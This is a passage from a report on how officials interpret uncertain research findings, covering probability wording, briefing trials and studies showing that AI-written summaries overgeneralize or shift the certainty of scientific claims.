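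One reason may be that the policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators, who changed their answers less than the other policymakers did, may also have been reluctant to give a figure that differed from their government's position. The most charitable explanation is that some of them didn't accept the emissions path. A negotiator who thought governments would break their promises might have answered for the real world instead of the hypothetical one. Bosetti and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart.

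Policymakers who saw a chart with a dot for every model were more likely to give answers close to the forecasts, except for warming above 4 °C. That is the most dangerous category and the most important one for readers of a risk assessment to get right. The chart's format had no significant effect on the students, so a test on students alone would have suggested that the choice didn't matter. The policymakers rated all three charts equally credible, so asking for their opinion would not have helped much either.

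These tasks appear to be hard even for specialists. The four temperature ranges covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only 18% of the policymakers gave answers that did. The researchers rescaled the other answers.

### Numbers and words in security decisions

National security officials often resist putting numbers on their judgements. A 2015 memo told analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency not to use percentages to express likelihood. A common fear is that a number makes a guess look scientific and decision-makers then act on it too readily.

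Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether officials respond differently to probabilities given in words and in numbers. Their subjects were 407 officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel. They wrote three fictional stories, one each about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. In one version of the rescue story, it was "likely" that the hostages were at a certain compound and "very likely" that special forces could get them out alive if they were there. Other officials read the same story with "65 percent" and "80 percent" in place of those words. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported going ahead and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

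| Who answered | Which stories | Change in support for acting when the text gave numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three, in several versions | −0.10, not significant |
| The same group | Hostage rescue, middle version only | −0.92, significant |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middle version only | −0.81, significant |
| 1,458 people recruited online | All three, in several versions | −0.45, significant |

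Numbers didn't make officials more eager to act, and made them more cautious in the hostage story. In the second group of officials, average support for delay also rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The hostage result was the only significant one among nine versions in the first group, so on its own it could have been chance, but it appeared again in the second group. The evidence for this effect among officials still comes from only one version of one story.

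Friedman and colleagues left open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from distrust of numbers. A simpler explanation is that officials may have read "very likely" as about 90%, in which case seeing "80 percent" would have lowered their estimates. The scale in this experiment gave the words less extreme probabilities than the climate panel does. Adding numbers might therefore lower readers' estimates with one scale and raise them with another, without making anyone more cautious in general.

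### How sure officials are of their own judgements

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had officials estimate probabilities themselves. Those who used numbers were less accurate than those who used words, because they gave more answers close to 0% or 100%. The difference was not significant among the better-performing half of the officials.

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman later put similar questions to 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 58% of the time. This time, using words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference to their overconfidence.

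Friedman scored each answer with a standard measure called the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Each answer's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Giving a true statement a 75% chance scores 0.0625, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. The officials were fairly good at telling more probable statements from less probable ones, but they were so overconfident that they averaged 0.28, and about two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

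Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have done better on average by answering 50% throughout.

Friedman acknowledges that people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so these results describe their first instincts. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. But a minister with ten minutes for a briefing probably relies on instinct more than an analyst does.

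Readers take the panel's "very likely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the panel intended, while officials are too certain of their own guesses. These findings are compatible if people trust their own beliefs more than someone else's report, as the negotiators in Paris did.

### What local officials look for in a study

A long assessment presents findings and the strength of the evidence for them. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested how much weight officials give to each, using a November 2025 survey completed by 1,713 US local government officials. The researchers work at the People Lab, a research group at Harvard.

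The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Participants imagined working for a fictional city called Cityville, where their manager wanted ideas for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. They saw four tables, each comparing two programmes on 15 features, including the effect size, the cost, the evaluation method and whether the city council supported the programme. For each pair, they said which programme, if either, they would recommend. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed the chance of a recommendation.

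| Comparison | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| City can use existing processes, instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
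| Randomized experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2, not significant |

A randomized experiment compares people chosen by chance to join a programme with similar people who weren't chosen. A focus group is a guided discussion with participants. The experiment is far better evidence that a programme works, but the officials barely distinguished between the two. They also gave large effects the same weight whichever method produced them.

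The researchers asked some participants which programme they would pilot and others which they would implement, and the results didn't differ. An official may reasonably accept weak evidence for a pilot, because the pilot will produce better evidence, but participants who were thinking about the strength of the evidence should have demanded more before implementing a programme.

Spohn and colleagues suggest that a halo effect, in which one attractive feature improves people's opinion of the others, may be partly responsible. Participants thought the evidence for a programme was sounder when its effect was large, even though the effect size was no indication of the study's quality. Their ratings of how well the study had measured the effect rose by 0.33 standard deviations, and their ratings of how well the result would apply elsewhere rose by 0.17. These shifts are modest but worrying, because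 they imply that people would rate a weak study more highly if its result was striking.

Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points or standard deviations. In Cityville, 6% of low-income families faced eviction, and the standard deviation across similar cities was 3%. A large effect, half a standard deviation, would lower that share to 4.5%. The table could report this drop as 0.5 standard deviations, 1.5 percentage points or 25%, and 25% sounds much bigger than 1.5 points.

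The sample limits what we can conclude. The researchers emailed about 228,000 local officials, and only 0.7% answered. People who reply to an unexpected survey about evidence are probably more interested in research than their colleagues, so the typical official may care even less about methods. Most participants were frontline staff or lower-level managers, and only 2.5%, about 43 people, were elected, so the results are weak evidence about ministers or legislators. A table with 15 rows is also much easier to use than a long report, where the method may be in a chapter the official never opens.

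### How a narrower range can change minds in either direction

Researchers usually report a narrower range as they learn more. The reduced uncertainty can make officials either more or less ready to act.

Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, examined a real change in the climate panel's estimate of climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The panel gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021.

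According to Freeman and colleagues, an official who simply adopts the range in the latest report would become less willing to act. Warming above 4 °C now looks less probable to this official, and those extreme outcomes had been a large part of the case for action because damage rises steeply with temperature.

An official who had decided that the true figure was about 2 °C would have had little reason to reconsider after the 2013 report, because its range included that figure. The 2021 range excludes it. The panel hasn't ruled out 2 °C, since "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure is outside the range, but an official who wants to be accurate should now expect more warming than before. Freeman and colleagues conclude that people whom the earlier report failed to persuade may be the ones who strengthen their views.

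This result is theoretical and assumes that people update their beliefs logically. In the Paris experiment, more than 80% of the policymakers combined the forecast with their existing beliefs instead of adopting it, which is some reason to think the second official is more realistic. But the policymakers also gave the new evidence too little weight, so real officials would probably change their minds less than the theory predicts.

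### One AI finding in four formats

None of these experiments was about AI, so a hypothetical example with invented numbers can help show how far their results apply. Suppose an assessment includes an expert estimate of a 6% chance that, in the next year, an AI-assisted cyberattack will close a major hospital's emergency department for more than a day. The experts' estimates range from 3% to 9%, and their central estimate a year ago was 4%.

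| Format | What the official reads | What the studies support | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Such an attack is very unlikely." | Readers of climate sentences thought "very unlikely" meant much more than 10% | That officials would do the same with an AI risk |
| Word with number | "Such an attack is very unlikely (less than 10%)." | More estimates fell within the intended range, but most still didn't | That the improvement would be as large for officials |
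| Range | "The chance of such an attack is 3–9%." | Readers who saw a narrower range beside a word gave narrower ranges themselves | That the range would work without a word, or change a decision |
| Percentage change | "The risk of such an attack has risen by 50%." | Local officials were more likely to recommend a programme when a large benefit was a percentage change | That a growing risk would have the same effect as a benefit |

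An official who reads only the word "unlikely" might imagine a chance of 20% or 30%, several times what the experts meant. How the official would act is less clear, because the word also draws attention to the attack not happening. Adding "less than 10%" should bring the estimate down. This prediction is the best supported of the four, since the benefit of adding the number appeared in every language and across the political spectrum, though the participants were members of the public.

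The range gives the official more information than "less than 10%", which could also mean one in a thousand. Freeman and colleagues' reasoning implies that an official who had assumed a 1% chance should become more worried, and one who had assumed 20% should become less so, but nobody has tested this on a risk like this one. The hostage experiment is even harder to apply. Numbers made those officials cautious, which meant not sending in the soldiers. With the hospital finding, officials might disagree about which choice is cautious. One might think it is to pay for backup systems, while another might prefer to wait for better evidence before spending anything.

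The percentage change is accurate but the easiest figure to misuse. Rises from 4% to 6% and from 40% to 60% are both 50% increases, so an official told only "50%" can't tell which occurred. The People Lab results suggest that "50%" would make a stronger impression than "two percentage points". "Risen from 4% to 6%" is just as short and lets the official work out both figures.

The example also assumes that experts can produce a figure like 6%, which they often can't. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argue that for many new AI risks nobody can estimate the likelihood or severity with confidence. For instance, we may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow. They recommend that governments focus on limiting the damage and staying able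 to adapt.

For such a risk, the climate panel's confidence scale is more relevant than its likelihood scale. An assessment could report the 6% with "low confidence", or give no figure and explain why. But the experiments on the panel's wording tested only the likelihood words. The People Lab study comes closest to testing the confidence scale, because it varied the quality of the evidence, and officials in that study mostly looked at the size of the effect. If officials treat AI risks the same way, they may report a finding of "large risk, low confidence" to the minister as "large risk", and the halo effect could make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

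## Trials of short briefings, including one on AI

Field trials are closer to officials' ordinary work than the experiments on charts and probability words. Researchers send real material to a random group of officials, then track what they click on, write or do. Few such trials exist, and one was about AI.

### An email about AI to every state legislator

In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, two researchers at Purdue University worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe the trial in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. They sent each legislator one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, for example about growing competition between the US and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because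 of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral information about AI with a fact sheet. The control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

| Comparison | Engagement |
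|---|---|
| Story instead of the control email | About 30% higher |
| Story instead of expert information | About the same |
| Social and ethical angle instead of an economic and geopolitical one | About the same, in both parties |
| Legislatures with more staff and resources | Higher |
| States that had not yet passed a law on AI | Higher |

The 30% is a relative increase. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators responded to the control email, about 130 would respond to a story. Some of that gain may have come from giving legislators something more interesting to click on, because the control email was about a think tank rather than AI and linked only to the organization's website.

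The comparison between stories and expert information is more useful, since both kinds of email were about AI. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that expert information did no better than stories, because people in AI policy value technical expertise so highly. But finding no difference doesn't show that the two work equally well, because when only a small share of people respond to an email, even a trial of this size can miss a modest difference.

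The last two rows of the table show that legislators in states without an AI law were more interested, perhaps because they still had to decide what to do, but legislators with few staff responded less. Legislators with few staff presumably have the fewest other ways to learn about AI, so the emails seem to work worst for some of the legislators who need them most.

### What a click shows

Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were at least as "persuasive" as expert information and appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly". Clicks can't establish either claim, because a click, like a download, shows only that somebody in the office, possibly an aide, opened a page. Attending the webinar is a better sign of interest because it takes time, but it doesn't show what anyone learned.

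In other trials, clicks rose for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Penn State's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators and to state and federal staff. The two changes that most often increased engagement were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee. How common a problem was in the legislator's own state made little difference. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes another set of trials, on addiction. People clicked on a fact sheet significantly more often when the sender told a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject, even though the findings in the fact sheet were the same.

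Stories are particularly poor at conveying uncertainty. A legislator who remembers only that police wrongly arrested Williams remembers something true, but can't tell from it how often such errors happen. The examples Schiff and Schiff give concern things that had happened or were under way, so their result may not extend to invented scenarios like *AI 2027*.

The trial is also old for this subject, since it dates from 2021, when AI was new to most legislatures. The two parties responded alike then. A more recent paper, Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*, examines whether US AI policymaking, which looked bipartisan early on, will stay that way. It draws on a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If the parties are moving apart on AI, the same emails might no longer appeal to both.

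### Mayors who changed a policy

The best evidence that a briefing can change a decision comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a session on raising local tax revenue.

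The session lasted 45 minutes, including 15 for questions. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, then presented research on a simple policy, sending taxpayers a letter to remind them to pay. She showed the mayors an example letter, told them which features had worked, such as stating the deadline and mentioning fines, and gave the size of the effects, mainly a 12% improvement in tax compliance. The presentation used no jargon or regression tables. Each mayor left with a printed brief containing the same information.

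About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

That estimate applies to the mayors who attended. Among all the mayors invited, the increase was about four points. The estimate for attendees is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a plausible range from roughly zero to 21 points. But tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, gave answers that produced nearly the same figure. The officials' guesses about how well the letters work also became more accurate, so the mayors had apparently passed the information on to their finance departments.

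By the report's definitions this is instrumental use, although it isn't certain that the research caused the change. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation to send letters, with no evidence behind it, would have had the same effect. Some mayors may also have simply learned that the option existed. The researchers had also deliberately picked an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap, several randomized trials support them, hardly anyone objects to them, and mayors wanted the revenue.

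### Meetings against written material

Mayors who were invited to the session but did not attend later received an email with a link to the same brief. Relatively few clicked on it. Having skipped the session, they were probably less interested to begin with, but the printed version at least reached people who had just spent 45 minutes on the subject.

A trial in the US Congress comes closer to a fair comparison of personal contact with text. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers in 2019 to test the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme. Its staff trained researchers in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. They met with an office to learn what it was working on in child and family policy, then matched it with a team of researchers who knew that subject and arranged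 meetings. Depending on what the office wanted, the researchers might write a fact sheet, testify or comment on the text of a bill. Control offices got publicly available research material without the meetings.

Over the next six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and coders found language about research in 108 of them. The matched offices were no more likely than the control offices to introduce bills on the subject, but about 23% more of them than of the control offices introduced at least one with language about research. There had been no such difference between the groups in the six months before the trial.

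However, only around 60 offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were about equal in size, they differed by somewhere between six and eleven offices, depending on whether the 23% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The measure is also loose, because coders counted calls for new studies as well as references to existing ones. A bill could therefore qualify by ordering an agency to investigate a problem, which can be a sensible response to uncertainty but doesn't require using existing evidence.

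Crowley and colleagues also asked staff how much they valued research. Staff in the matched offices rated its value for understanding issues 7% higher than the control group did (p = 0.04). The two groups didn't differ in how they rated its value for making specific decisions, or for defending or attacking a proposal. One borderline result out of three is thin evidence, though it fits Weiss's belief that research mostly works by changing how people think about a problem.

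The trial can't show that meetings alone made the difference, because the programme also asked offices what they needed. A written brief that answered an office's own question might have done nearly as well. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 separate requests for evidence in an earlier pilot, which shows there was demand for the service.

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial of a mostly written version, which some of the same researchers ran during the pandemic. They sent up to 75 emails over about a year to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and to their staff, while 1,016 other legislators got none. Each email came from a named researcher, who linked to a fact sheet of one or two pages and offered to answer questions. Legislators who were sent the emails wrote 24%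 more social media posts about Covid that contained research language than those who were not.

An average email led to about two real exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify. That makes around 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 legislators, so at most about one in twenty had any personal contact. Most of the effect therefore probably came from the emails themselves, unless the few legislators who made contact changed their posting a great deal. Personal contact seems helpful but not essential.

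A program found research language in legislators' posts by searching for phrases like "data shows" and "evidence-based", so a post that used one of these phrases but misstated the data would still have counted. Scott and colleagues did not set out to check whether the posts were accurate, but accuracy would matter more than research language for a report with uncertain findings.

### Readers with and without an opinion

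Policy briefs are the usual alternative to long reports, and policymakers disagree about how useful they are. In one survey, 79% of respondents called them valuable, although critics said some of the questions were leading. In another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, people working in policy rated briefs among the least useful sources, below reports, statistical databases, events and advice from individual experts. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) discuss both surveys in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* and test a brief by experiment.

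Their brief summarized a systematic review of agricultural programmes, including home gardens and crops bred to contain more nutrients. Readers got one of three versions at random, and a fourth group served as the control. The first contained only the findings. The second added an opinion piece on what they meant. The third included the same kind of commentary under the well-known name of Lawrence Haddad, who then directed the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain. The institute's Impact and Learning Team (2012) called this a test of "the Haddad effect" in a blog post.

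Readers who started with strong beliefs hardly changed them. The brief helped some of those who started with none to form beliefs that matched the evidence. Which version people read made no difference to their beliefs.

Beynon and colleagues followed up with readers after one week and three months, and found that the opinion piece and the famous name affected actions more than beliefs. They suggest in *Passing on the Hot Potato* (2012) that readers may be more inclined to share a brief when they get a sense of the person behind it. Women were less likely to act than men, and readers' sense of their own influence also affected whether they acted.

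Sharing a brief is useful if it reaches someone who needs it. But if a famous name gets a brief forwarded more without helping anyone understand it better, it also creates more chances for people to leave out a qualification when they pass the findings on.

More than 800 people took part, according to Research to Action (2012). They were highly educated volunteers with an interest in the subject, not typical officials, and they reported their own actions. IDS's *Exploring the impact of research communications* mentions two further limits, that people rarely use a policy brief on its own and that the review behind this brief may not have given readers much to act on.

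### Length, contact and something to do

| What people received | Length | Personal contact | A specific action to take | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email about AI | One email with a link | None before the webinar | Register for a webinar | Stories raised engagement by about 30% |
| Session on tax letters | 45 minutes and a printed brief | An instructor who took questions | Send letters, with an example to copy | Use of letters rose by about 10 points among mayors who came |
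| Match with researchers in Congress | One or more meetings | Yes, the core of the programme | Depended on the office's request | About 23% more offices introduced bills with research language |
| Emails during the pandemic | Up to 75 emails with short fact sheets | Only for those who replied | Varied | 24% more Covid posts with research language |
| Policy brief on agriculture | One brief | None | Little | Strong beliefs barely changed, and some readers formed new ones |

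The trials in this table show that some short formats had some effect compared with nothing or with a blander alternative. They don't show that shorter is better, because none of the researchers gave half of the officials a long report and the other half a short one on the same findings. The most successful format also took 45 minutes, which is more time than most ministers would give to a single finding.

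The mayors at the Brazilian session had little to work out for themselves, because they had a goal, a tool that served it and a letter they could copy. The AI emails had no equivalent, so a legislator convinced that facial recognition or competition with China mattered still had to find a policy. Readers of the International AI Safety Report, which makes no recommendations, are in much the same position, so the Brazilian result is weak evidence of what such a report can achieve by itself.

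The effects cannot be ranked because the outcomes differ too much. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of municipalities sending letters is a change in what local governments do, while a 30 percent increase in engagement with an email could be short-lived.

### From tax letters to uncertain risks

All but one of these trials tested whether officials would notice or adopt research. Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on how officials weigh strong and weak evidence, which is closer to the problem with AI. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. They then offered each official the result of one real study, naming the country and the number of children involved, and asked again.

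The officials wanted the information. They gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. On average, their new estimate was a mixture of what they had thought before and what the study had found:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

For an ideally rational reader, the ratio w / (1 − w), where w is the weight given to a study, should grow in proportion to the study's size if nothing else about the studies differs. One study, from Colombia, had about 11 times as many children as another, from Jamaica, but its ratio was only 1.8 times as high. For example, an official who gives the smaller study a weight of 25% should give the larger one about 78%, but officials who behaved like the average in this experiment would give it only about 38%.

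Hjort and colleagues can't say whether officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little. The first error would leave officials too reassured by the small early trials on AI and biological weapons, and the second would make them slow to respond when better evidence arrived. The result was similar in the People Lab experiment, where sample size made little difference to US local officials.

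About a quarter of the Brazilian officials didn't change their estimate at all, but on average the officials were no more willing to accept results that agreed with them than results that didn't. Education for young children is a fairly uncontroversial subject, though, and the same may not be true of AI regulation.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a reminder letter is probably a cheap measure such as incident reporting, which an official could support after a short briefing. The Brazilian trial doesn't show that a 45-minute session could prepare anyone to decide on licensing or halting the development of the most advanced models. Those decisions depend much more on how likely a catastrophe is.

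The policy-brief experiment also suggests that the first briefing on a subject matters more than later ones. In 2021 many state legislators probably had no firm view on AI, and a good brief might have given them an accurate one. If the first thing they read left out the uncertainty, later corrections may have had little effect. The experiment tested volunteers on agriculture, so this idea still needs to be tested on legislators reading about AI. Click counts would not show whether officials understood how sure the experts were. Researchers could instead send officials the same AI finding with and without a statement of how weak the evidence is, then ask them a few weeks later what the finding was and how sure the experts were.

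## Summaries written by AI models

People wrote the briefings in all of those trials. An official can now get a summary of almost any report from an AI model within about a minute, and the model determines which of the report's qualifications are included.

### What officials may use, and how much they use it

In 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). A year later it bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and by August 2026 staff were using about half of them. Both chambers now allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). In 2023 the Senate limited chatbots to research and evaluation or non-sensitive data, according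 to FedScoop. A March 2026 memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, relaxed those limits and listed "summarizing information, preparing talking points and briefing material" among Copilot's uses.

House staff may not give a chatbot information about constituents, create deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. None of these rules covers the accuracy of summaries. Most of the staff whom reporters interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined someone for breaking them. In summer 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna stayed within the rules when pasting a chatbot's summary of an amendment, including the words "Claude responded", into the public record of the defense bill. Some offices are stricter, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin's,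 which bars staff from using AI to write final products and carries out unannounced checks.

According to the ministerial statement *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), 20,000 UK civil servants tried Copilot in late 2024. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) covers 3,549 staff, most of whom had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues. Of those who answered its survey, 65% used Copilot every day. Summarizing documents, including lengthy reports, was one of the main uses.

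Use across the whole civil service is lower. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that about a quarter of those who answered the 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 57% in the science and technology department, which handles AI policy, and about 22% in the pensions department, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. A person quoted in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* said many civil servants also use ChatGPT on their own phones, so official figures probably miss some use.

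These figures don't show how many officials use AI to summarize long scientific reports. The closest evidence is in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week in November 2024, 300 staff kept a diary of every time they used Copilot. Of the 1,424 uses they recorded, only 45 (3%) were for summarizing research, compared with 234 for transcribing or summarizing meetings. The share for research may have grown since.

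Australia ran a similar trial with more than 50 agencies in 2024. One participant, quoted in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, worried that Copilot "could cause myself and colleagues to lack deep knowledge of topics".

### How a past result becomes a general fact

Suppose a report contains this invented sentence: "In one small trial, volunteers using an AI model did better on practice tasks than volunteers using only the internet, which suggests that such models may help novices make biological weapons." A chatbot shortens it to "AI models help novices make biological weapons."

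| Original | Summary | What the reader no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| "In one small trial" | Left out | How little evidence there is |
| "volunteers … did better" | "help novices" | That the result describes particular people in the past |
| "practice tasks" | Left out | That nobody tested the real activity |
| "suggests that such models may help" | "help" | That the researchers were unsure |

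Someone checking the summary for invented facts might find nothing wrong, because its words come almost entirely from the original.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They had 10 models summarize 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and had some of the models summarize 100 full medical articles as well. This produced 4,900 summaries, in which they looked for three kinds of broad claim:

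- A claim about a whole category of people or things, where the original described only those studied.
- A result in the present tense, where the original used the past tense.
- A recommendation, where the original only described a result.

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it contained at least one such claim and the original contained none. One original reported that a diabetes drug at two stated doses "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" in young people. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

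Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized 29% to 73% of the medical abstracts, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts wrote for a professional journal. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, for example, about 55% of the AI summaries would have, rather than nearly 100%.

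Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that a summary would make a broad claim. DeepSeek overgeneralized 29 of 100 abstracts without that instruction and 67 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, improving from 14 to 8.

These percentages count broader wording, which isn't always wrong. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" is often harmless, and 54% of the original abstracts already contained a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified any of the broad claims. Added recommendations would matter most for a report that deliberately makes none, but they were rare. With the simplest instructions, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in at most 3% of summaries.

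### Turning papers into policy briefs

A policy brief is harder to write than a summary because it has to explain what a finding means for a decision. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for AI models built from 85 scientific papers whose authors had also written a policy brief. Its 18 tasks follow the stages of writing a brief: completing passages, understanding the science, summarizing it, writing the brief and checking claims against the paper.

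The researchers found that briefs by AI models commonly left out essential details such as numbers and methods, invented figures or causal claims, were too technical or wordy, and made vague recommendations with little support. Grok 3, the best of the 13 models, averaged 77 out of 100. No model averaged more than 86 on checking claims, so a second model's approval is a weak guarantee that a brief is right.

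Wu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on 639 further examples, which they had selected from 5.6 million policy documents.

| Model | Overall score | Summarizing | Writing briefs | Checking claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6 → 64.3 | 64.4 → 78.3 | 65.8 → 77.6 | 76.3 → 80.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.5 → 71.6 | 71.8 → 84.2 | 77.3 → 78.6 | 82.5 → 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4 → 73.4 | 74.6 → 86.4 | 84.8 → 81.5 | 84.3 → 84.1 |

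All three models improved overall, but the two larger ones improved almost entirely at summarizing, and the largest got worse at writing briefs. One AI model graded the summaries and briefs, and another had polished the training examples, so some of the gain may come from a style that AI judges score highly.

### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced all of those models. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent ones on whether they preserve the certainty of a text. In one task, the models rewrote single-sentence scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies:

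| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Journalists writing about the same findings changed the certainty only 24% of the time, even though newspaper style can encourage confident wording. The comparison with the models is rough because the journalists had more context and different aims. GPT-5.4 mostly erred towards caution, so it is no longer safe to assume that every model overstates findings.

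A test on 500 whole abstracts is closer to what officials do. Smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures come from an AI judge. On single sentences, its ratings matched the consensus of human readers more closely than a typical reader's did, but the readers often disagreed with each other. Belem and colleagues had not checked the judge against people on longer texts, so the figures for abstracts are less reliable.

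Belem and colleagues did reduce the average share of altered news rewrites, from 64% to 42%, by telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common. That removes the overall bias, but a summary can still misinform a minister by overstating one risk and understating another.

Skilled human writers also still write better summaries than AI models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had readers rank human summaries against those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, without telling them who had written which. The human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Readers found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but thought GPT's and Claude's read more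 smoothly.

Omissions are harder to notice in a smoothly written summary. Some staff in the pensions department's trial noticed and corrected "overly generalised summaries", but they were often checking material they already knew. An official who asks for a summary of a report on AI risk usually does so because the material is new to them, so they are less likely to notice what is missing.

Models also interpret probability words as meaning higher probabilities than people do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Neither using larger models nor asking for an explanation reliably fixed this. People already overestimate the probability that "very unlikely" is meant to convey, so an official who asks a chatbot to turn the phrase into a percentage may get an even higher figure.

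An AI summary also depends on which part of a document the model receives. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, a model rated results as stronger when given a paper's abstract than when given its discussion section. The test covered only one model, but the same risk applies to long assessments. For example, the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report doesn't explain how far experts disagree about loss of control, so a model that receives only that summary can't get this information from it.

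Some models released since these tests may preserve uncertainty better. But in the tests by Belem and colleagues, larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, so general progress in AI may not be enough to solve the problem.

### Asking about page 140

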